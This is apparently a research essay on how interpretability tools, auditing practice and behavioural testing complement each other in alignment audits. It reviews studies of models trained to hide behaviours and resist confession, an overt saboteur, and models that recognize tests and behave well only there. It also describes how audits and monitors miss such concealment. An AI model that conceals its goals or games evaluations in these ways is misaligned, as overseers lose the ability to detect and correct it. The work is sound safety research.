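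Under the product form, skill in one task is worth most when the other tasks are done well, so competition brings workers of similar skill together. The effect of this matching can be large in audits. Suppose two developers each have a misaligned model to audit. One set of tools and one team of auditors are good and each succeed 90% of the time, while the other set and team each succeed 10% of the time. Pairing the good tools with the good auditors, and the weak tools with the weak auditors, gives an expected 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 successful audits across the two developers. Pairing good with weak gives 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

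This argument for concentrating talent applies to people and computing power because only one team can use them at a time, so it does not apply to a published method, which every team can use at once.

Kremer also assumes that firms cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. AI agents may weaken that assumption, because a developer can cheaply repeat an audit. If an audit succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts by the same agent with the same tools are unlikely to be independent, because every attempt will miss a behaviour that the tools cannot reveal.

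When work proceeds in stages, Kremer finds that the most skilled workers end up in the later ones, because a late mistake wastes everything that came before. This is a reason to put strong people on audits, at the end of the chain that starts with theory. Stages also allow a funder to stop early. If a theory costs 1 unit and has a one-in-four chance of holding up, and tools based on it cost 4 units, waiting to see whether the theory holds up before building the tools reduces the expected cost from 5 units to 2. The delay could matter more than the money saved if dangerous systems arrive soon.

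Markets help firms coordinate because a company with excellent staff in most roles will bid more for an excellent person in the last one. Research funders have no equivalent of these wages to guide them. Kremer shows that even in a market, workers invest too little in their skills if employers cannot observe them well, and that an economy can settle at either a low or a high level of skill. Two research funders can get stuck in the same way. With an alternative worth 0.0200, a funder should support I only if r exceeds about 0.19, and the funder considering U faces the same calculation. Both will invest if each is confident that the other will, but neither will if each expects the other to stay out. A public commitment to fund U could therefore be worth more than its direct effect, because it gives the other funder a reason to support I.

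The two programmes can start at different times under such a commitment. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm may do best to upgrade two strongly complementary inputs at different times if each upgrade has a fixed cost. For a funder, r is the chance that U succeeds in time to be useful, so a gap in funding for audit practice this year does not by itself make r low.

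### Interpretability as foundation or layer

Researchers disagree about how far interpretability is enabling work of this kind, though some call it a foundation. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal components that cause a model's behaviour, can supply evidence for audits, certification, insurance and procurement. It proposes building models with "audit hooks", permanent records that let an outside auditor trace an output to the computations behind it. An insurer, for example, could examine how robust the model's safety-critical components are.

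Interpretability is a shared input with many partners, most of which are not ready. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the tooling, training and institutions for governance based on it do not exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive but false account of a model gives auditors unwarranted confidence. They are therefore arguing for the value interpretability would have as infrastructure at high r, while r is still low.

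Naseem places interpretability alongside training methods that work on a model's behaviour. For example, research comparing the internal circuits of models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback found changes mainly in how responses begin and in their style, while the circuits for knowledge and reasoning stayed largely the same. Such a finding could help developers see what their training fails to change, but it lowers the risk only if somebody then designs better training. Naseem also cautions that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can accurately detect information that the model never uses.

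*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it easier to tell which explanation is right when several fit the model's outward behavior. Gao points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce what a model does.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, sees interpretability as one useful layer of protection but does not expect it to detect deception reliably. One difficulty is that auditors who find no deception in the parts of a model they understand cannot rule it out in the rest. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead.

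Nanda's team has accordingly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and give quick feedback. They also recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

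Calling interpretability a "foundation" implies that it complements other safety work, while calling it a "layer" implies that it is a substitute, so the two words imply opposite signs of joint importance. Interpretability complements audits if it supplies evidence they need, but it is a substitute for behavioural tests if it serves as a separate detector behind them. The same probe might run as an independent monitor and also help an auditor decide what to ask, so an analyst should model the two uses separately.

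The safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals would also need to rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand. Suppose a probe for deception fires whenever researchers give a model a fake opportunity to escape, but the model has done nothing visibly wrong. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade decision-makers to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had strong scientific support.

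The benefit of better detection could depend heavily on whether auditors can reproduce the bad behaviour they detect. Suppose auditors using internal evidence detect half of all misaligned models. The developer halts the release in 10% of these cases if the evidence is only internal, and in 80% if the auditors can also reproduce bad behaviour. If they can reproduce it for a fifth of the models they detect, the developer halts 12% of misaligned releases. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 80% would increase the share of misaligned releases halted by about 7 percentage points. If the auditors could reproduce the behaviour in four-fifths of detected cases, the same improvement in detection would add about 20 points.

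Behavioural evidence can also depend on internal evidence. Internal evidence can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, which they might never have found by testing behaviour alone. If a model has sabotaged research, evidence about its internals can help show whether this was an accident or a sign of dangerous aims. Redwood Research cautions that researchers who search hard enough for damning inputs might make any model look misaligned.

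Some uses of internal evidence don't require wide agreement. Staff who already trust a detector can restrict how they use a suspect model, or study which training methods remove the problem. A company could also commit in advance to act on certain internal evidence. In the example above, if such a commitment made managers act on internal evidence as often as on behavioural evidence, the developer would halt 40% of misaligned releases, whether or not the auditors could reproduce the behaviour.

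### Testing a claim of foundational value

One objection to crediting work for what it enables is that almost any work can be called foundational. People can connect nearly every topic in computer science or psychology to AI safety through a long enough series of steps, and if funders assume that each step holds, they will always find a large benefit at the end. They could then use enabling value to excuse any project's low score.

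Anyone who claims that work has foundational value should therefore specify the partner that will use the result, the probability in the risk model that will change, and an observation that would show the link is absent. "Understanding neural networks will help alignment" includes none of these, and "Interpretability will help audits" includes only the partner. The next table lists claims that a funder could check.

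| Claim | Partner | Probability that changes | Observation that would show the link is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools improve audits | Audit practice | Failure to supply usable evidence (x) | Trained auditors find no more hidden behaviours with the tools than without them |
| Internal evidence helps halt releases | Behavioural testing | Managers' failure to act on a finding | Inputs suggested by internal evidence reveal bad behaviour no more often than inputs from ordinary testing |
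| A theory of superposition improves tools | Tool development | Failure of direction I | Tools designed without the theory work equally well |
| Explanations of trained networks improve training | Training methods | Misalignment (p) | Explanations predict a model's behaviour no better than running it on samples at the same cost |

The last row describes the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its executive director, Paul Christiano, sets out the plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it against a better measure of success. The plan depends on all computational phenomena having good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and on finding them being tractable for neural networks, which he thinks has a below 50% chance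 of being true.

Christiano also estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If that whole reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, full success would have to cut the risk by 4 percentage points, or a fifth. Christiano is judging his own project, but his estimates are specific enough for others to dispute. He also expects that, if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

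ARC's work is also a backup for existing alignment and control methods. Christiano puts the chance that these methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and presents ARC's approach as the most promising alternative if they do. Better conventional methods would therefore reduce the value of ARC's explanations, while better ways of using explanations in training would increase it. Christiano points out that detection work also lacks a complement, because developers who discover that a model is misaligned may have no good way to fix it.

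Past successes can show that such links exist. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several, starting with a 2013 method for tracing a classifier's decisions, which its inventors used to build a more accurate image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a network that copy patterns from earlier text, led to better designs for another type of model. In each case, it is clear which work benefited, and the improvement can be measured. But these findings improved performance rather than reducing risk, and a list of successes leaves out the findings that had no such benefit. The examples make it plausible that interpretability would improve safeguards, but they don't indicate by how much.

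Common ways of describing research make it easy to overlook the other work it depends on. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives each research agenda its own theory of change, a short account of how the work is supposed to help. Its entry on pragmatic interpretability says researchers can quickly develop monitoring and control tools with a measurable effect on problems such as hidden goals. A funder would also need to know who will run the tools and what they will do when the tools flag a possible problem.

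A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to demanding a theory of change at all, arguing that it is nearly impossible to give one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before developing them.

The objection is right that the test would have rejected some great science. But it gives a funder no way to tell the next Darwin from the many researchers whose theories will enable nothing, since none of them can name a partner. A funder can still support exploratory work if it has already explained something puzzling or its researchers have a record of doing so. The risk model should then leave the work's value blank, because not knowing what the work will enable is no evidence for either zero or a large number.

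## Interpretability tools in alignment audits

Researchers can use an auditing game to test whether better tools improve audits. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor who does not know what it is tries to find it, with or without a particular tool. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can check the auditor's answer, which they could not do in an ordinary audit, where nobody knows what there is to find. The tool's uplift is the increase in the auditor's success rate when the tool is added to what the auditor already has.

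People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game in which three of four human teams uncovered a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to compare tools. In 2025 Anthropic built AI agents to play the same game, since researchers can restart an agent as often as they like. Most evidence on auditing tools now comes from such agents.

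In the audit model, an audit's success rate is (1 − x)(1 − y), and uplift corresponds to the rise in that rate when a tool lowers x and the auditor's skill stays the same. To tell whether tools and audit practice are complements, researchers would also need to know how uplift changes as auditors improve.

### Adding one tool to a fixed auditor

AuditBench has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four kinds of training. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in some models with chat transcripts that demonstrate it and in others with synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with only examples of unrevealing answers or with a stronger method, called KTO, that also penalized confessions.

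The auditor was an agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This test is lenient, since a developer would still have to work out which guess was true. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

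Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Three of them take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text. AuditBench includes a plain version of each, in which the agent writes its own prompts, and a scaffolded version, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

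| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The techniques and the scaffolding appear to be complements, but the benchmark lacks a configuration needed to check this. For text completion, the agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs with neither, about 35% with the technique alone and 58.0% with both. The benchmark doesn't test the scaffolding alone, which would be an auxiliary model that sends large batches of ordinary chat questions. If that configuration succeeded in s% of runs, the interaction would be 58.0 − 35.0 − s + 35.5, or 58.5 − s percentage points. If the batches added nothing to ordinary chat, s would be 35.5 and the interaction would be 23 points. If they reached 58% without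 text completion, the interaction would be close to zero and text completion would make no difference.

White-box tools read or change a model's internal activations or weights. AuditBench tested five: sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next words; activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations; and two kinds of steering, which add a vector to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, from adding one of these tools.

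| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| Chat transcripts | About 0 | −3.8 |

The 6.7-point gain is an average over very different tools. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below the default agent on those models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, and 82.6% on the document-trained models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and then had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

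A laboratory that tested white-box tools only on the easiest models would therefore expect a benefit that disappears when models are better at concealing their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, and advise testing tools on models trained in many ways.

### From evidence to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They told a classifier what the hidden behaviour was and asked whether each of a tool's outputs pointed to it. This comes close to measuring 1 − x separately, whereas an agent's success also depends on y. Some tools supplied good evidence but still did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

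Agents often used tools poorly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model begin with words it would probably have used anyway.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in many scenarios. Agents with these summaries asked the target only about one question for every three that the default agent asked, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up on Petri's suggestions. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent. But they found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the default agent. Honesty steering caused a similar problem,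 because it often produced false confessions of misalignment.

The remaining cause is that recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the evidence. The cheating model described at the start is one example. In another, Petri's summaries directly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

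Agents sometimes turn evidence into a finding. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The default agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in 8, because the tool showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The tool helped only because the agent could ask good follow-up questions, which is the relationship between directions I and U in the audit model.

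### When the model can explain itself

A white-box tool adds less if the auditor can learn why a model acts as it does by asking it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested this with 720 small language models. Each makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed attributes. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite attributes that their rule does not use.

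The auditor sees ten of a model's decisions and predicts others. It may also see either the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. The most successful tools used gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each attribute. Relevance patching refines this method.

| What the auditor sees | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, truthful explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
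|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the model's explanations are absent or false, the gradient-based tools add about 3 to 5 points. When the explanations are truthful, relevance patching still adds 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone, but asking the model adds 8.8. Researchers who compared the tool only with the ten decisions would therefore credit interpretability with a gain that the auditor could have achieved by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

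They also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of all this information, the gain in accuracy from adding W lies between zero and

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X would learn about Y from W. The best auditor predicts whichever answer is more likely, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance of the probability of "yes" from one half. Adding W can raise this accuracy by at most the average amount it changes that probability. Pinsker's inequality limits this average change to the square root above.

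If a complete, truthful explanation already determines the auditor's decision, a white-box tool can add no information relevant to that decision, so its last-in value is zero. The explanation and the tool are therefore substitutes, though each can help by itself.

The bound is less helpful when the explanation is incomplete. A gain of 5 points requires only 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of the uncertainty in a coin toss, so the bound rules out a useful gain only when W adds almost nothing. The bound also allows the explanation and the tool to be complements. Suppose a model says yes when exactly one of two hidden switches is on, and each switch is independently on half the time. If the explanation reveals one switch and the tool reveals the other, the auditor can predict the answer every time with both, but no better than chance with only one.

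Real auditors can also do worse than the bound's lower limit of zero because, unlike an ideal auditor, they may fail to ignore a misleading tool, as the agents in AuditBench did.

Zhong and colleagues did not give an auditor both truthful explanations and a white-box tool. If the gains from truthful explanations and relevance patching were additive, accuracy with both would be 88.2%. If relevance patching added nothing to the explanations, accuracy would stay at 81.8%, which would mean an interaction of −6.4 points. They had an AI agent spend about a day improving an auditor that initially combined explanations and gradients, but they did not test the improved auditor on models with truthful explanations.

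Pando measures how a tool's benefit changes with the number of decisions the auditor sees. When explanations were absent or false, relevance patching added about 10 points for an auditor who had seen three decisions. For an auditor who had seen ten, it added 4.7 points without explanations and 3.7 with false ones. The tool and additional decisions are therefore substitutes over this range.

However, the tool reveals only part of a rule. When rules used four attributes and models gave no explanations, relevance patching raised the auditor's F1 score for naming the right attributes (which penalizes both omissions and false inclusions) by 22.7 points. The auditor's accuracy in predicting decisions rose by only 3.6 points, because it also needed the thresholds at which those attributes change the decision. A method for finding thresholds might therefore complement relevance patching.

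Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps the paths that lead to an output) did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the scores measure. Whether an attribute belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, compared with 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which attribute was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

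### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and samples again to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

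These experiments provided questions with known answers. A separate agent, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

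None of the three tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with two target models, with predictors from three companies, and after an AI spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. The predictors took the tools' outputs into account, but the misleading outputs offset the helpful ones. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

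This is good evidence that the tools do not help an auditor predict the effect of an edit from a transcript. It is weaker evidence about whole audits, because the predictor cannot question the target model or change its activations. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid both, since either would come close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. But if a tool is useful mainly for deciding what to test next, as the sparse autoencoder was for the model that opposed AI regulation, CHIVE would not measure most of the tool's value.

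CHIVE also supplies the hypothesis, and defenders of interpretability often say that suggesting hypotheses is interpretability's strength. Karvonen and colleagues doubt this defence. In four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a behaviour, they found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. They still think interpretability is most useful for questions whose answers nobody can check by experiment, such as whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. However, they treat their negative result as a bad sign for those harder cases.

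### How the target model's training affects uplift

Interpretability tools have done better on models with a single planted purpose. Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four runs would have reached 43% if they were independent and a perfect judge picked out any correct answer. The runs probably tended to fail in the same ways, or the pooling step overlooked some correct answers.

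Anthropic reports that interpretability and training-data search were key to winning the game. This could mean that the agent needed both, in which case they are complements, or that either could provide the crucial clue, in which case they are substitutes. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates might be lower on a new one.

In a separate replication of the hidden-goal model, Anthropic found that simple black-box methods failed to uncover the goal. A relevant sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited biases in the system that had scored its answers during training. Anthropic did not run an auditing game with this model, so it could not tell whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

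Training on a narrow subject can make a model unusually easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after such training. Even on unrelated web text, the average difference over the first few tokens pointed to the training subject. An agent given this information identified the broad subject for 82% of 33 models with no exchanges, and for 91% after five. The best black-box agent identified it for 39% after 50 exchanges.

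These traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. In tests on models that had learned false facts, all their agents failed when the data contained equal amounts of relevant and unrelated text. This helps explain why CHIVE's results are so different. Narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it doesn't stand out.

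The training method affects how well interpretability tools work, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools' success still varied widely. The tools were often less successful when the quirk had been part of a model's original preference training, which is a more realistic way for a model to acquire one.

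*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) raises a related doubt about Pando. Many of Pando's models had lost some of their general conversational ability. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with a different method and found that the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most. This is only a correlation, but damage to the models may explain part of the logit lens's poor result.

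They also planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in 163 models that answer medical questions. The auditor could always question the model, and in some audits it could also use one of three white-box tools. All three tools helped it find the race bias, but one of them, steering towards honesty, made it worse at finding the age bias. An auditor without tools did better on models that stated the bias in their written reasoning, as Pando's results would suggest. But the race bias was the easiest of the three to find, so the tools' benefit was not limited to cases where questioning had failed.

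### What one-tool experiments can identify

Most of these experiments measure a tool's first-in value, which can vary greatly between auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make an AI system fail in specified ways, with and without help from an AI assistant. The assistant raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of them never succeeded with or without it. The other 36 therefore gained an average of about 20 percentage points. This suggests that the assistant complements some skill that the 35 lacked, although harder targets or bad luck might also explain their failures.

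First-in values can sometimes show that two tools are substitutes. On the model that opposed AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, so a perfect combination of tools could add only 15 successes. The sparse autoencoder alone added 7, and an activation oracle alone added 13. No agent had both tools, but because their separate gains sum to 20, their combined gain must be at least 5 less than that sum, apart from sampling error. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 of 16, so adding the sparse autoencoder to either could gain at most one more success.

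This reasoning gives no information about models where every tool fails. On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate across configurations was 22.2%, and no single tool helped much. A pair of tools might add nothing, or might find most of the behaviours that each tool misses on its own. Testing one tool at a time is least informative on these models, which is also where complementary tools would be most valuable.

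Removing components from a complete auditor measures last-in values instead. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an automated auditor that tries to get a coding agent to carry out harmful tasks. The full auditor succeeded in all ten test cases, but in none when its specially trained model was removed and in only two when its set of strategies was removed. It still succeeded in all ten without its method for rewriting prompts, but needed nearly twice as many turns. The last-in values are therefore 10, 8 and 0 cases. They sum to 18, more than the ten cases the full auditor succeeded in, so at least two of the components must be complements. Ten cases against one target are too few to estimate the size of the interaction.

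A third type of experiment tests a complete audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent work together to audit five models. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is useful evidence about the audit as a whole, but it does not separate the contributions of the person, the agent and the tools.

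### A factorial experiment

To measure an interaction, an experimenter needs the auditor's success rate with neither improvement, with each alone and with both. If these rates are s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁, the interaction is

s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀.

For directions I and U in the audit model, this is 81 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 64 percentage points. Multiplying it by p gives 0.0640, which matches their interaction in the risk.

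A real test of complementarity could vary access to sparse autoencoder features and the quality of audit practice, for example by adding a procedure that turns each suspicious feature into several specific questions for the model. It should also vary how strongly researchers have trained the target against confession, because AuditBench found that this training can turn a tool's gain into a loss. With two levels of each factor, the experiment would have eight combinations, all of which should use the same target models and the same underlying agent.

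Auditors without the features should receive irrelevant output of the same length, to separate the effect of the information in the features from the distraction of extra text. Some targets should have no planted behaviour, so that the experiment also measures false alarms. The experimenter also has to decide whether an auditor with two improvements gets more time. With a fixed limit, the agent has to split its attention between two tools, which can make them look like substitutes even if they would be complements in a longer audit.

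Such an experiment takes four times as many runs as estimating a single uplift with the same precision. It needs four combinations instead of two, and with the same number of runs per combination, the estimate of an interaction has twice the variance. AuditBench's 12 tools form 66 pairs, so testing them all at 896 additional runs per pair would take 59,136 more runs. It would be more practical to test a few pairs for which there is a specific reason to expect an interaction.

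Researchers should calculate the interaction from success rates, since these determine the risk. Many statistical models use log-odds instead, which can give a different result. Suppose two improvements each add 1.5 to the log-odds of success and do not interact on that scale. If the success rate starts at 10%, either improvement alone raises it to 33% and both together raise it to 69%, so they are complements in terms of risk. If it starts at 50%, either alone raises it to 82% and both together raise it to 95%, so they are substitutes.

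No one appears to have published a full factorial experiment on interpretability tools in alignment audits. Minder and colleagues come closest, because they varied both access to activation differences and the number of exchanges with the model. Their log-odds regression estimated the effect of each factor but included no interaction term.

*Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) reports a full factorial experiment on a different kind of audit, which checks the work of question-answering agents. The three factors were receipts that record what the agent did, a rule for stopping once the evidence is sufficient, and a guard against conflicting evidence. The table shows the false acceptance rate for each of the eight combinations.

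| Decision rules in use | Without receipts | With receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Stopping rule | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Conflict guard | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| Both | 7.6% | 6.2% |

The two decision rules are substitutes. Without receipts, the stopping rule lowers the false acceptance rate by 15.3 percentage points and the guard lowers it by 19.6, but together they lower it by only 21.2. The receipts have no effect by themselves, but they lower the rate by a further 1.5 points when the stopping rule is in use and by 1.7 when the guard is. They therefore complement each rule, although the effect is small, and an experiment that tested them only by themselves would have missed it.

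## Evaluations that depend on reading model internals

The hidden behaviours in auditing games usually appear whether or not the model detects the audit. Real models, however, may behave well in a test only because they detect it. Such detection is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model's output mentions it. When it changes behaviour, a behavioural test gives less information about how the model will behave in deployment. Reading the model's internals might recover some of that information, and interpretability would then complement behavioural testing even if it never exposed a hidden goal directly.

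### The chance that a test reveals a problem

Suppose a misaligned model recognizes a share g of an audit's tests. A recognized test reveals the problem with probability c, and an unrecognized one with probability d. The chance that a test reveals the problem is

D = g·c + (1 − g)·d.

For example, if c = 0, d = 0.50 and g = 0.80, then D is 0.10, which matches the probability of usable evidence in the audit model. Scenarios that tempt a misaligned model more strongly might raise d to 0.90, but the benefit depends on the rate of recognition.

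| Share of tests recognized (g) | D with present scenarios | D with better scenarios | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

Recognition also makes a pass less reassuring. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability of misalignment, aligned models always pass, and d is 0.90. A pass then lowers the probability to 1.1% if models never recognize tests, but only to 8.4% if they recognize 80% of them.

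Repeating similar tests may not help much. With d at 0.50 and g at 0.80, ten tests have a 65% chance of revealing the problem at least once if the model recognizes each one independently, but only a 20% chance if it recognizes either all ten or none. Anthropic describes a case like this in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies the release), quoted in Willison (2025). It withheld the full results of one set of tests, made up of many variants of three extreme scenarios, because the model often said that it was in a test and Anthropic expected that it also recognized the variants on which it said nothing.

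Suppose researchers can suppress recognition inside the model, and that doing so restores ordinary behaviour in a share m of the recognized tests. With c = 0, the chance of revealing the problem becomes d[1 − g(1 − m)]. The table uses m = 0.75 and g = 0.80.

| | Present scenarios | Better scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition left alone | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Recognition suppressed | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Better scenarios raise D by 0.08 when researchers leave recognition alone and by 0.32 when they suppress it, so the two improvements are complements. Together they raise D by 0.62, which lowers the risk in the audit model by 0.0062 with the present auditors and by 0.0558 if direction U has improved audit practice.

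The benefit of suppression depends on the gap between d and c. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, suppressing that recognition doesn't help the auditor. High awareness alone is therefore weak evidence of complementarity. An experiment also has to show that behaviour changes when awareness falls.

### What behaviour alone can establish

Behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model is aligned if a misaligned model would recognize every test and behave exactly as an aligned model would. The two models would then produce each possible set of results with the same probability, even though the misaligned one behaves badly outside tests. No statistic calculated from the results could tell them apart, so an auditor should be exactly as suspicious after the tests as before.

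The argument assumes that recognition never fails, that the imitation is perfect, and that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. It also assumes that the auditor initially gives the second model a nonzero probability, since otherwise the auditor would have no uncertainty to resolve.

The assumption of perfect recognition (g = 1) matters most. If c is zero and the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − (1 − g)d. With d = 0.50 and g = 0.80, 22 passes cut the odds by a factor of ten. At g = 0.99 it takes 460 passes, and at g = 1 passes don't change the odds at all. Behaviour can therefore still provide strong evidence about a model that sometimes fails to recognize a test, provided the tests differ enough that it doesn't recognize all of them.

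The argument does not show that access to internals would solve the problem. The two imagined models compute different functions, so they must differ somewhere inside, but an auditor would have to know which difference matters. Researchers normally test methods for reading such differences on models whose behaviour they already know, and a new model might work differently.

### How researchers reduce evaluation awareness

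Researchers first look for a direction in the model's activations that represents being in a test. A common method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in this respect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to an AI evaluator and the other that it was talking to a real user. If h is the model's activation at a chosen layer, the direction is the average difference across the pairs:

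v = average of [h(evaluation prompt) − h(deployment prompt)].

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder feature that becomes active in artificial scenarios, such as one for fictional content.

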